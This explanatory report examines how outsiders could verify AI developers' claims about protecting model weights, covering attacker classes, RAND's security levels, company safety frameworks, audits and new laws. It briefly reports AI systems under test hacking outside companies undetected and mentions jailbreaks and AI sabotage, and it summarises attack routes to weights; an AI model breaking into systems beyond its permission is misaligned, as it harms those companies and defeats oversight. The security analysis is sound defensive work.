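# Verifying AI developers' claims about the security of their model weights

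## What does it mean to say that model weights are secure, and what would count as checking it?

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, computers feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights little by little until the model predicts the data well. Anyone who has the trained weights, a description of how the model's parts fit together (its architecture) and enough computing power can run the model.

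Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Customers send questions to a server, which runs the model and returns answers, so they never receive the weights. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Once weights are published, guarding particular copies has no value, as RAND (2024), an American research organisation, notes in its study of how to protect weights. The claims discussed here therefore come only from developers that keep their weights private.

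A thief who copies a model's weights gains a great deal, because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent for such a model to process a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but that is a much smaller secret, more people know it, and an expert might infer it from the weights.

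A stolen copy also escapes most of the developer's safeguards, because many of them are not in the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes those for Claude Opus 4: separate models that read questions and answers in real time and block help with biological weapons, slower monitoring afterwards, and a vetting process for customers who need an exemption. These safeguards run on systems the developer controls, so a thief can run the model elsewhere without them. The thief can also retrain the weights to weaken any refusals the developer trained into them. The developer cannot recall the copy. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites leaks from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

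Some related security problems don't involve stealing the weights. In distillation, a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a different model to imitate them. US security agencies say that China-based companies do this to American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). RAND includes distillation among the attacks to guard against, but the rival gets an imitation, not the weights themselves. People can also use a model improperly without having its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one of Anthropic's most capable models ran without its bioweapon filters for about two weeks, and nobody took any weights. Anthropic could end that access the day it found out, which it could not have done with a stolen copy.

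### Where the copies are

Model weights are hard to guard partly because copies are kept in several places. RAND considers five environments that need protection: the cluster that trains the model, the systems on which researchers modify it, the servers that run it for the developer's own staff, the servers that run it for the public, and the premises of any other organisation that runs the model for itself. Backups are further copies to protect. Encryption helps protect weights stored on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda drawn from interviews and a workshop with experts, describes this as a window of vulnerability that only specialised hardware can close.

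Many of these machines belong to other companies. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased models with nobody outside the company except its partner Microsoft (quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*). Anthropic runs its models in Amazon's and Google's data centres, and the essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that those two companies could extract the weights if they chose to.

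A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so a claim that the weights are secure has to cover every copy. RAND notes that a developer can protect its weights thoroughly and still lose them through an additional, less secure copy. An outsider who wants to check the claim therefore first needs a complete list of copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining a model's weights to a few physical locations, because anyone who wants to monitor how a model is used has to monitor every running copy. Confinement requires extremely strong security, including against insiders, and another party must be able to verify that security.

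### Who might take them

Attackers differ in money, skill and patience, and RAND sorts them into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states. Broadly, a developer has to worry about criminals, insiders and states. Criminal groups mostly exploit known software flaws and stolen passwords, and move on if a target is too expensive to attack. Insiders already have legitimate access, which gets them past much of the defence. States can spend years on one target, stockpile software flaws that nobody else has found, and use spies as well as hackers.

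The categories overlap in practice, because a state's easiest route may be an insider. RAND's list of 38 ways to get at weights includes bribery, extortion and placing one's own candidate in a job, as well as armed break-ins and more familiar kinds of hacking. The experts RAND consulted generally considered insiders a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else. Gekker and colleagues point to North Korean operatives who obtained American IT jobs under stolen identities, and to a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 share filing that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and would continue to do so, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

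AI is narrowing the gap in skill between criminal and state hackers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) states that the sophistication of an operation no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, and CyberScoop summed up the finding as the end of state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. This is a problem for anyone who promises protection against criminals but not states, because if ordinary criminals acquire skills that only states used to have, the same defences will stop fewer of the attacks that the promise seemed to cover. States presumably keep their other advantages, such as spies, money and legal power over companies on their soil.

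### A control, a working control and a secure system

Developers make their promises about weight security in safety frameworks, which are published policies that require stronger protection for models with more dangerous capabilities. Under its framework in 2025, Anthropic tested each new model for certain abilities, including the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A model with that ability fell under the ASL-3 Security Standard, which required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had the ability, so it applied the standard as a precaution.

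One of the measures it listed was a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. This relies on the weights being large, and those of the largest models run to terabytes. If the limit were ten megabits a second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take a little over nine days to get out, which may be long enough for somebody to notice.

People can make three quite different claims about such a limit, and public discussion often slides from one to another:

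- **The control exists.** Engineers have set the limit. A visitor with access to the configuration could confirm this in an afternoon.
- **The control works.** The limit applied on every connection throughout the year, including the weekend when somebody wanted to lift it to move a large dataset, and staff followed up the alarms. Auditors call this operating effectiveness, and confirming it takes records that cover a period.
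- **The whole system would stop a given attacker.** This goes far beyond the limit, since a thief may never run into it. A bribed technician can carry out a disk, and a partner's data centre may have no such limit.

An outsider can know that a developer has many controls and still not know whether the system is secure. RAND stresses that heavy spending against one type of attack does not make up for a gap against another, because each type can be a separate path to the weights. The inference from controls to security is weak even for someone who has every document, and RAND calls judging which real systems meet its requirements "a challenging and even controversial task". Anthropic's list of measures (the limit on outgoing data, approval by two people, control over the software on staff computers) is useful, but on its own it is only the company's word that certain controls exist, offered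 in support of a much larger claim about most attackers.

### Why a theft may not show

The lack of a known theft doesn't show that model weights are secure, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, working as before. SecurityWeek notes that a capable intruder could take weights and misuse them "without anyone being aware".

Intrusions can go unnoticed, even clumsy and unintended ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that AI systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies undetected (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other*, 2026). Those companies may not have had strong defences, so the case is weak evidence about AI developers in particular. RAND's evidence is more relevant to attacks by states. It reports that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last years before anyone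 discovers them, and national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Even a company that notices a breach may not tell the public. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging early in 2023 and stole details of its technology, though apparently no training data or algorithms. OpenAI told its staff and board, but the public learned of the breach the following year from press reports, relayed in ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024).

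The absence of a reported theft is evidence that a model's weights are secure only to the extent that the developer would detect a theft and the public would then hear of it. Somebody has to check both of those claims too. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks it equally likely that the weights have or have not been stolen. If a theft would have had a 10% chance of becoming public by now, hearing nothing should lower the observer's estimate of theft from 50% to only about 47%. If that chance were 90%, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 9%. A known theft, by contrast, would immediately be strong evidence against a claim of security.

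### Kinds of checking

The alternative is to examine the defences. Gekker and colleagues say that standards for AI security have multiplied, but organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to tell whether anyone complies with them. Several of the group work for Irregular, a company that sells such assessments, and they disclose this interest. Most of the tools they would adapt from other fields are old.

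| Kind of checking | Who does what | What it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The developer describes its own security | What the developer says it does |
| Certification | An outside body compares the organisation with a published standard and issues a certificate | Whether listed controls exist and, in some schemes, whether they worked over a period |
| Attack test | Authorised attackers try to break in, within agreed limits | Whether those attackers got through, in that time, by those routes |
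| Audit | Independent experts study confidential records and systems, question staff and reach a reasoned conclusion | Whether controls exist and work, and sometimes whether the whole system is adequate |
| Accreditation | An authority, often a government, approves an organisation for sensitive work | Whether the organisation meets that authority's requirements |
| Inspection | Officials with a right of entry look for themselves | What is actually on the site, and whether it matches the records |

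These kinds of checks overlap. An audit, for example, may well include an attack test. They also differ in how long the checking lasts. A certificate may rest on an annual visit, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Gekker and colleagues offer as a model, stations at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses "auditing" to mean rigorous verification of a developer's claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. It describes self-reporting as companies "checking their own homework" and notes that the practice has a poor record in other industries. That is fair as a general rule, but a company's admission that its defences fall short is more credible than its praise of them.

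### What any verification needs

Whichever tool the checker picks, four things have to be in place.

Checking a security claim requires a standard precise enough that a developer could fail it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of zero for quantitative thresholds on containing its models. That developer had promised controls that would make theft "extremely difficult" for attackers other than states, and eventually for states too. Even a successful theft would not contradict this promise, because something can be extremely difficult and still happen. But a company given an exact list of controls may work through the list while its real weaknesses lie elsewhere, which is why Gekker and colleagues want assessors to test what a company has implemented as well as its documents.

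The checker also needs access to configurations, access records, the list of copies, and the staff who run the systems. Little of this information can be public because a detailed description of the defences would help a thief, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details are legitimately confidential. Other industries usually handle this by letting a few outsiders see the confidential material and report their conclusions.

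Much therefore depends on who these outsiders are. They must be competent, which for claims about state hackers means knowing how state hackers work, and governments hold much of that knowledge. They must also be independent, but according to Brundage and colleagues, developers can at present substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that involve non-public information.

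Finally, the public has to be able to see the conclusion, along with what the checkers examined, when, and how confident they are. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change so fast that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so the date matters. A finding about weight security could become misleading if the developer adds a new data centre or gives a new partner a copy of the weights.

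An episode from December 2026 shows what happens when some of these are missing. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, which is enough to stop criminals but not capable states. The assessments used a scale, though RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. There was also a plausible checker, since Anthropic said that RAND had made the assessments. But Anthropic disputed the newspaper's characterisation of them and said that RAND had worked without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The public got the conclusion from two unnamed people, so readers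 could not tell what the reviewers had looked at. The best corroboration came from Anthropic's own risk report that August, which said its safeguards were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel techniques.

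## What do developers promise about weight security, and could an outsider tell if they broke the promise?

METR, a research group that tests AI models, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such frameworks. The companies revise them often, with nine versions so far from Anthropic and four from Google DeepMind, so anyone checking whether a developer kept a promise has to know which version was in force at the time.

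The frameworks make four types of statement about weight security, and a breach of each would look different.

| Type of statement | Example | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a named attacker | Anthropic, 2025: be "highly protected against most attackers" | A theft by an attacker the promise covers, or a realistic test in which such an attacker reaches the weights |
| Apply named controls | OpenAI, 2026: encryption, multi-party approval, detailed logging | Records showing that a control was missing, switched off or bypassed |
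| Reach a dated goal | Anthropic, 2026: harden its internal systems by July 1, 2027 | The date passes and the work is not done |
| Recommend a level for the whole industry | Anthropic, 2026: security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 | Nothing, since the company has not promised to reach it alone |

### Promises about attackers

The public probably most wants a promise to stop a particular kind of attacker, because it is a promise about the result. But catching a developer breaking that promise is very hard. Even if a theft becomes public, somebody still has to establish who did it, because the promise covers only some attackers. The developer would have a strong incentive to conclude that the thief was a kind it had never promised to stop. Testers can simulate an attack instead of waiting for a real theft, but they need the skills of those attackers and permission to use them.

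Google DeepMind's current wording also makes a breach harder to prove. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, the company raised its standard for models with dangerous potential for misuse to "Security Level 2+", which is the second of RAND's five levels plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company go ahead if the weights reach the recommended level "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate", for example because its security matches that of other models with similar capabilities. An outsider who somehow proved that Google DeepMind had missed Level 2+ would therefore not have proved a breach, because the company could reply that it had judged its security adequate on other grounds.

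Some promises are worded so loosely that nobody could tell if they were broken. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the group SaferAI that quotes several companies' 2025 frameworks, found that xAI said it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" but gave no detail on what they were. Meta wrote that access to its most dangerous models would be "strictly limited to a small number of experts". Someone with the access records could check that if there were an agreed definition of "a small number".

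### Promises about controls

Amazon's 2025 framework describes the company's security infrastructure in nearly three pages, and names the encryption standard and the certified key-management service it uses. Microsoft promises specific protective measures for its high-risk models. An inspector could tell whether a company had broken promises like these even if no one had stolen its weights. But keeping every promise of this type would not make the weights secure.

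OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out its approach to severe risks, requires security controls for models that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not specified its response to the next level, "Critical". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026, with its models approaching that level in hacking ability, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind, tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, and said it was preparing another version of the framework. These may have been good decisions, but OpenAI had not previously published a list of controls for Critical models that an outsider could compare them with.

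The other document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and exists to meet legal requirements. It names controls for unreleased weights: encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, multi-factor login, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs. OpenAI also says that independent assessments confirm that its security works. It calls its list of measures "non-exhaustive", which protects it from the charge that it left something out but also means that nobody can tell from the list what the full set of controls should be.

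### Promises with dates

Outsiders have caught developers breaking promises, though not about weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recounts that xAI had committed to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. Anyone could see that the document was missing. Precise deadlines also make it harder for a company to overlook its own lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of model tests three days later than its policy required. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushing them.

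Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, includes some for security. By January 1, 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work, and it would use AI to search them for signs of theft or suspicious behaviour by insiders. By July 1, 2027, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements that would make its internal systems harder to break into.

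Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents, including these deadlines, as public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. One goal was to explore what its research would look like under extreme security. On May 5, 2026, ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic moved the deadline to September 30 so that staff could work on more general hardening. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, though it said it had not focused on matching physical security controls. If a company can move a deadline shortly before it is due, it can avoid ever missing one. But Anthropic published the change, its reasons and the old goals, so outsiders can at least track the delays.

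### The ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic's 2025 standard, which its May 2025 implementation report reproduces in full, is the most detailed promise about which attackers a developer's security covers. The standard covered politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or roughly ten other groups with state-level resources that can devise new attacks using unknown software flaws. Anthropic reasoned that the model shouldn't meaningfully add to the harm these attackers could already do.

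Whether the promise covers a state therefore depends on the state's methods. A state that managed to steal the weights would very likely have targeted the company, and Anthropic could then truthfully say it had never promised to stop that attack.

To show that it met the standard, Anthropic had to satisfy four criteria:

- Threat modelling: work out who might try to steal the weights and how, and plan to keep this analysis up to date.
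- Security frameworks: follow and, where necessary, extend industry standards on access, the security of software and hardware suppliers, monitoring, staffing and existing guidance.
- Audits: develop plans to assess the design and implementation of the security programme and report the findings to management.
- Third-party environments: document how models that run on a partner's systems will meet the same criteria.

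Of the four criteria, the one on audits comes closest to what an outsider would want. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent checks of its threat modelling, a review of whether a sample of controls worked in practice, and periodic tests by expert attackers. But the criterion required only plans for audits, with results going to management. Anthropic could meet it without showing any outsider an audit report, and Anthropic itself decided whether it had met all four criteria.

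#### The change to insiders

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats its security standard promised to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote, and put the standard into effect later that month.

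The footnote matters because of how it defines "sophisticated". The word suggests skill, but the definition depends on access. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither. The standard still listed employees among the attackers it covered, but after the change it no longer covered the employees best placed to take the weights. (Whether it covered the staff of cloud providers is a separate dispute.)

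Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reproduces a change log in which the company gave its reasons. Anthropic was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought they would be more likely to get unguarded use of a model through a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so employees did not change the risk much. On AI speeding up AI research, it was worried about sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which mostly doesn't depend on theft.

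The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable. The point about numbers is weaker, because one employee who posted the weights online could give any number of people an unguarded model. Having few capable employees makes a theft less likely but no less harmful. Given the timing, outsiders also can't tell from the published text whether Anthropic had re-examined the threat or had found that it could not meet the old wording in time.

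#### What the implementation report showed

The May 2025 report is unusually informative. Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 new controls, described four of the main ones in some detail, and matched groups of measures to each of the standard's criteria. It also admitted that its limits on outgoing data were preliminary and that its remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Outside auditors had reviewed its early designs and suggested important improvements.

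An outsider can use this report to see whether Anthropic addressed each criterion, but not how well. A hundred controls might provide a lot of protection or a little, depending on what they are and how many exceptions staff have. The report doesn't name the auditors, and the findings it describes cover the design of the controls, not whether they work in practice.

The most precise figure in the report is for staffing. Anthropic had expected the standard to require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security and related matters, and it reported 5.2%. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, that would be 52 people, and classifying three of them differently would bring the figure below 5%. The figure therefore depends on what counts as "security-adjacent" work, and it measures effort rather than security.

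### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy. Version 3.4, in force from July 2026, does not list attackers that the company commits to stopping. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls". It may change the specifics as long as the measures stay at least as robust.

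This is still a promise, but only not to weaken security. Somebody with access could check it by comparing today's controls with those of May 2025, while the public has only the 2025 report's partial description for comparison. In the roadmap, Anthropic now describes its earlier aim of being highly protected against most attackers as something it hopes and expects to achieve. It writes there that "we cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", because attackers keep adapting.

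Anthropic has moved its more demanding language to a column of recommendations for the industry. It thinks developers would probably need security roughly in line with SL4, RAND's second-highest level, if their models could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate AI research. For automated research, it also recommends that no insider, not even the chief executive, be able to use a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. This could matter soon, because the company considers it plausible that its systems will automate AI research as early as the start of 2027.

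#### Who checks the new promises

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its security measures and how effective they are. If its practices later differ from the description, it must track and report any noteworthy changes. It also promises to discuss, where relevant, whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. Any reader could notice if a report were late or left out that discussion, but it would take much more access to tell whether a report was false or overoptimistic.

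The policy provides for some outside scrutiny, but little of it concerns weight security. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one, or if a report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated research and the report's public version omits important information. The reviewers must have expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities but need not have expertise in computer security. A separate review, roughly once a year, covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that Anthropic followed its process without assessing whether a criminal group could steal the weights.

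Anthropic's own staff may be better placed than outsiders to notice a broken promise. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Reports, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. But an employee who publicly revealed a particular weakness in the defences might help a thief.

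#### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the safeguards it had imagined for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5, the highest security level, is "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its higher standards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. In the policy itself, it adds that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

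The argument from impossibility is strong for SL5. It is a much weaker explanation for why Anthropic loosened its promise about ordinary attackers, since Anthropic says in the same announcement that the ASL-3 standard proved feasible at a reasonable cost. The relevant argument for that change is that nobody can guarantee results against attackers who keep improving. This is true, but the 2025 standard required Anthropic only to make a case that it was highly protected against a published list of attackers, and critics could dispute that case.

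Anthropic also says that listing specific controls for future models in advance proved "overly rigid". However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that a company that adopted the best wording already in use among its peers would score 54% on the study's scale, compared with 34% for Anthropic, the highest scorer. Companies could therefore write more specific promises, although the study can't show that they keep them.

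Some researchers cited in the study also worry about policies that depend on what competitors do, because each company that relaxes its standards gives the others a reason to relax theirs. Anthropic's 2025 policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival developed the same capabilities without equivalent protection. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. The study credits Anthropic with explaining its 2026 changes at length, but found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without clear justification. For instance, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places.

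### How the frameworks scored

The SaferAI study compared twelve frameworks using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving lower scores for phrases such as "we may consider". Two of the researchers then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

For what the study calls containment measures, meaning security against theft of the model, 60% of the score depended on how precisely the company defined its measures and 40% on proof that they were sufficient. A company with a strong process for outside verification could earn its score that way instead. A separate criterion asked whether the company said how strong its security had to be at each level of danger. Seven of the twelve companies scored as follows, often very differently on the two:

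| Developer | Containment measures: defined and shown to be sufficient | Required strength of security: stated for each level of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 49% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 40% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 63% |
| Meta | 10% | 38% |
| xAI | 0% | 13% |

Amazon describes its controls best but says little about what they must achieve. Google DeepMind says little about its controls but scores well on required strength because it refers to RAND's security levels. A checker needs both a list of controls to inspect and a target to judge them against. The highest score for outside verification that containment measures were sufficient was 25%, which only Anthropic and OpenAI reached.

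Because these scores rate documents, the study acknowledges that a company with excellent security would do badly if its framework were terse, and that detailed promises would score well even if the company ignored them. Some of the documents have also changed. The study credited version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy for a detailed list of basic measures that version 3.4 no longer contains, so the newer version would probably score lower on containment under the same method.

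### What the law requires

Several governments have begun to require these previously voluntary documents by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach and also requires a published framework. Neither law sets a minimum level of security for the weights.

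The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outside attackers. They submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see less. For example, OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a public summary of the framework it maintains under the code. European officials may therefore be able to check a company's conduct against wording that the public cannot read.

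California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. The exact wording therefore matters to outsiders, and companies have a reason to keep it vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. OpenAI and Anthropic both address their legal duties in frameworks separate from their better-known voluntary policies, so breaking a promise in a voluntary policy may not violate the law.

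A regulator could most easily prove a violation where the legal document names a control. For example, if OpenAI let an engineer approve their own access to unreleased weights, the regulator could compare that with the company's published statement that it uses multi-party approval. It would be much harder to prove that a company's security was not "appropriate".

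## What do RAND's security levels measure, and can an auditor use them?

Google DeepMind states its security goals using the numbered levels in RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, and Anthropic uses the same levels to describe what it thinks the industry needs. For each level, the study describes the attackers a company should be able to stop and lists measures against them. A promise to reach security level 3 (SL3) therefore looks much easier to check than a promise of "appropriate" security. An auditor can check whether a company has taken the measures, but can't as easily check whether those measures would stop the attackers.

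### How RAND built the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, six worked on information security for national security agencies, and the rest came from the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. With their help, RAND described five classes of attacker, listed the ways to steal weights, estimated which classes could use each method, and then chose defensive measures for each security level.

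It calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines them by the resources behind a single operation:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
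| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4: standard state operations | 100 people, including experts in spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
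| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State resources, plus access built up over decades |

RAND says the description of resources takes precedence over the names of the classes, which are only illustrations. A lone criminal whose AI tools did the work of ten professionals would therefore be running an OC3 operation. If such tools spread, a company that changed nothing could stay at SL2 while more people became able to get past its defences.

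RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same, but the measures required only partly overlap. A company might therefore be well protected against outside criminals and badly protected against its own researchers, and no RAND level describes that combination.

The 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
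- using stolen or guessed credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- going around the main defences, for example through a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI
- eavesdropping and reaching into isolated networks
- physical entry
- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting, pressuring or planting people

RAND looked for a real case of each attack route. Where it found none, it kept the route only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that were not public. Some routes are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

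The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed by each route. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. These are a few of the scores:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a software flaw unknown to the vendor | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
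| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Getting one's own candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reading signals that equipment leaks, such as radio emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The numbers are less certain than they look. RAND calls them a "center of mass" of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The experts agreed much more about criminals than about states. An attacker "succeeds" by getting closer to the weights, but may still be several steps away from them. The scores are also for attacks on an average technology company with ordinary security, so they don't measure how an attacker would fare against a company that had adopted RAND's advice.

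RAND used the scores to assign each defensive measure to a security level. A measure against a particular route first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that route. Leaked signals, for example, score 1 for criminals and 2 for standard state operations, so protection against them begins at SL4. Nine routes in the published scores are rated 1 for every attacker below OC4, although RAND's text counts eight. A score of 1 still allows up to a one-in-five chance of success, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises when many attackers try.

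### What each level contains

For each level, RAND lists the minimum security measures it estimates a system needs to reach that level. It calls these lists benchmarks, and each includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | What the system should do | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateurs | Multi-factor login, a log of access to the weights, a yearly internal review |
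| SL2 | Likely stop most opportunistic professionals | Weights on servers only, monitoring of copies, a break-in test by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Likely stop crime syndicates and insiders | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, approval by two people, tests by an elite outside team, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Likely stop most standard operations by leading states | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing (processing inside a protected area of the chip), four independent layers |
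| SL5 | Plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

SL2 leaves out insiders altogether, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

RAND doesn't offer the levels as a standard and provides the benchmarks "for informational purposes only". It expects the benchmark lists to need correction and says they should inform a security team's decisions rather than override them. It accepted the risks of a fixed list because more flexible frameworks let each company decide what good security means, and companies can reach very different answers.

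The experts largely agreed on the contents of SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. On the higher levels, some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about which measures contribute most to security. So even a careful auditor who certified a company at SL4 would be taking a side in an unresolved argument.

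### Why a level is hard to audit

A security level is a prediction about how a system would hold up against attacks, most of which have not happened. For example, saying that a system "can likely thwart a crime syndicate" means that it would likely stop ten professionals with $1 million and several months. An auditor can observe only settings, records and people, and has to infer from them whether the system would stop such an attack.

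RAND's definitions don't give a probability for "likely", which makes them harder to apply. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of stopping any one operation, which most people would call likely. If it faces ten independent operations, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will succeed. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, though that total covers all their targets. A company could therefore meet the definition of SL4, on a natural reading, and still expect to have its weights stolen eventually.

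#### A worked example at SL3

Imagine a developer whose best model takes up one terabyte. An auditor arrives to check four of the SL3 measures.

RAND's benchmark limits the number of people with access to the weights. It allows 20 people to make copies, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them through an interface that limits output. The auditor would take the list of permissions from the access system and compare it with staff records. The list should include automated accounts and any administrators who could grant themselves access. Because a company can remove permissions before a visit, the auditor would also want lists from random dates in the past year.

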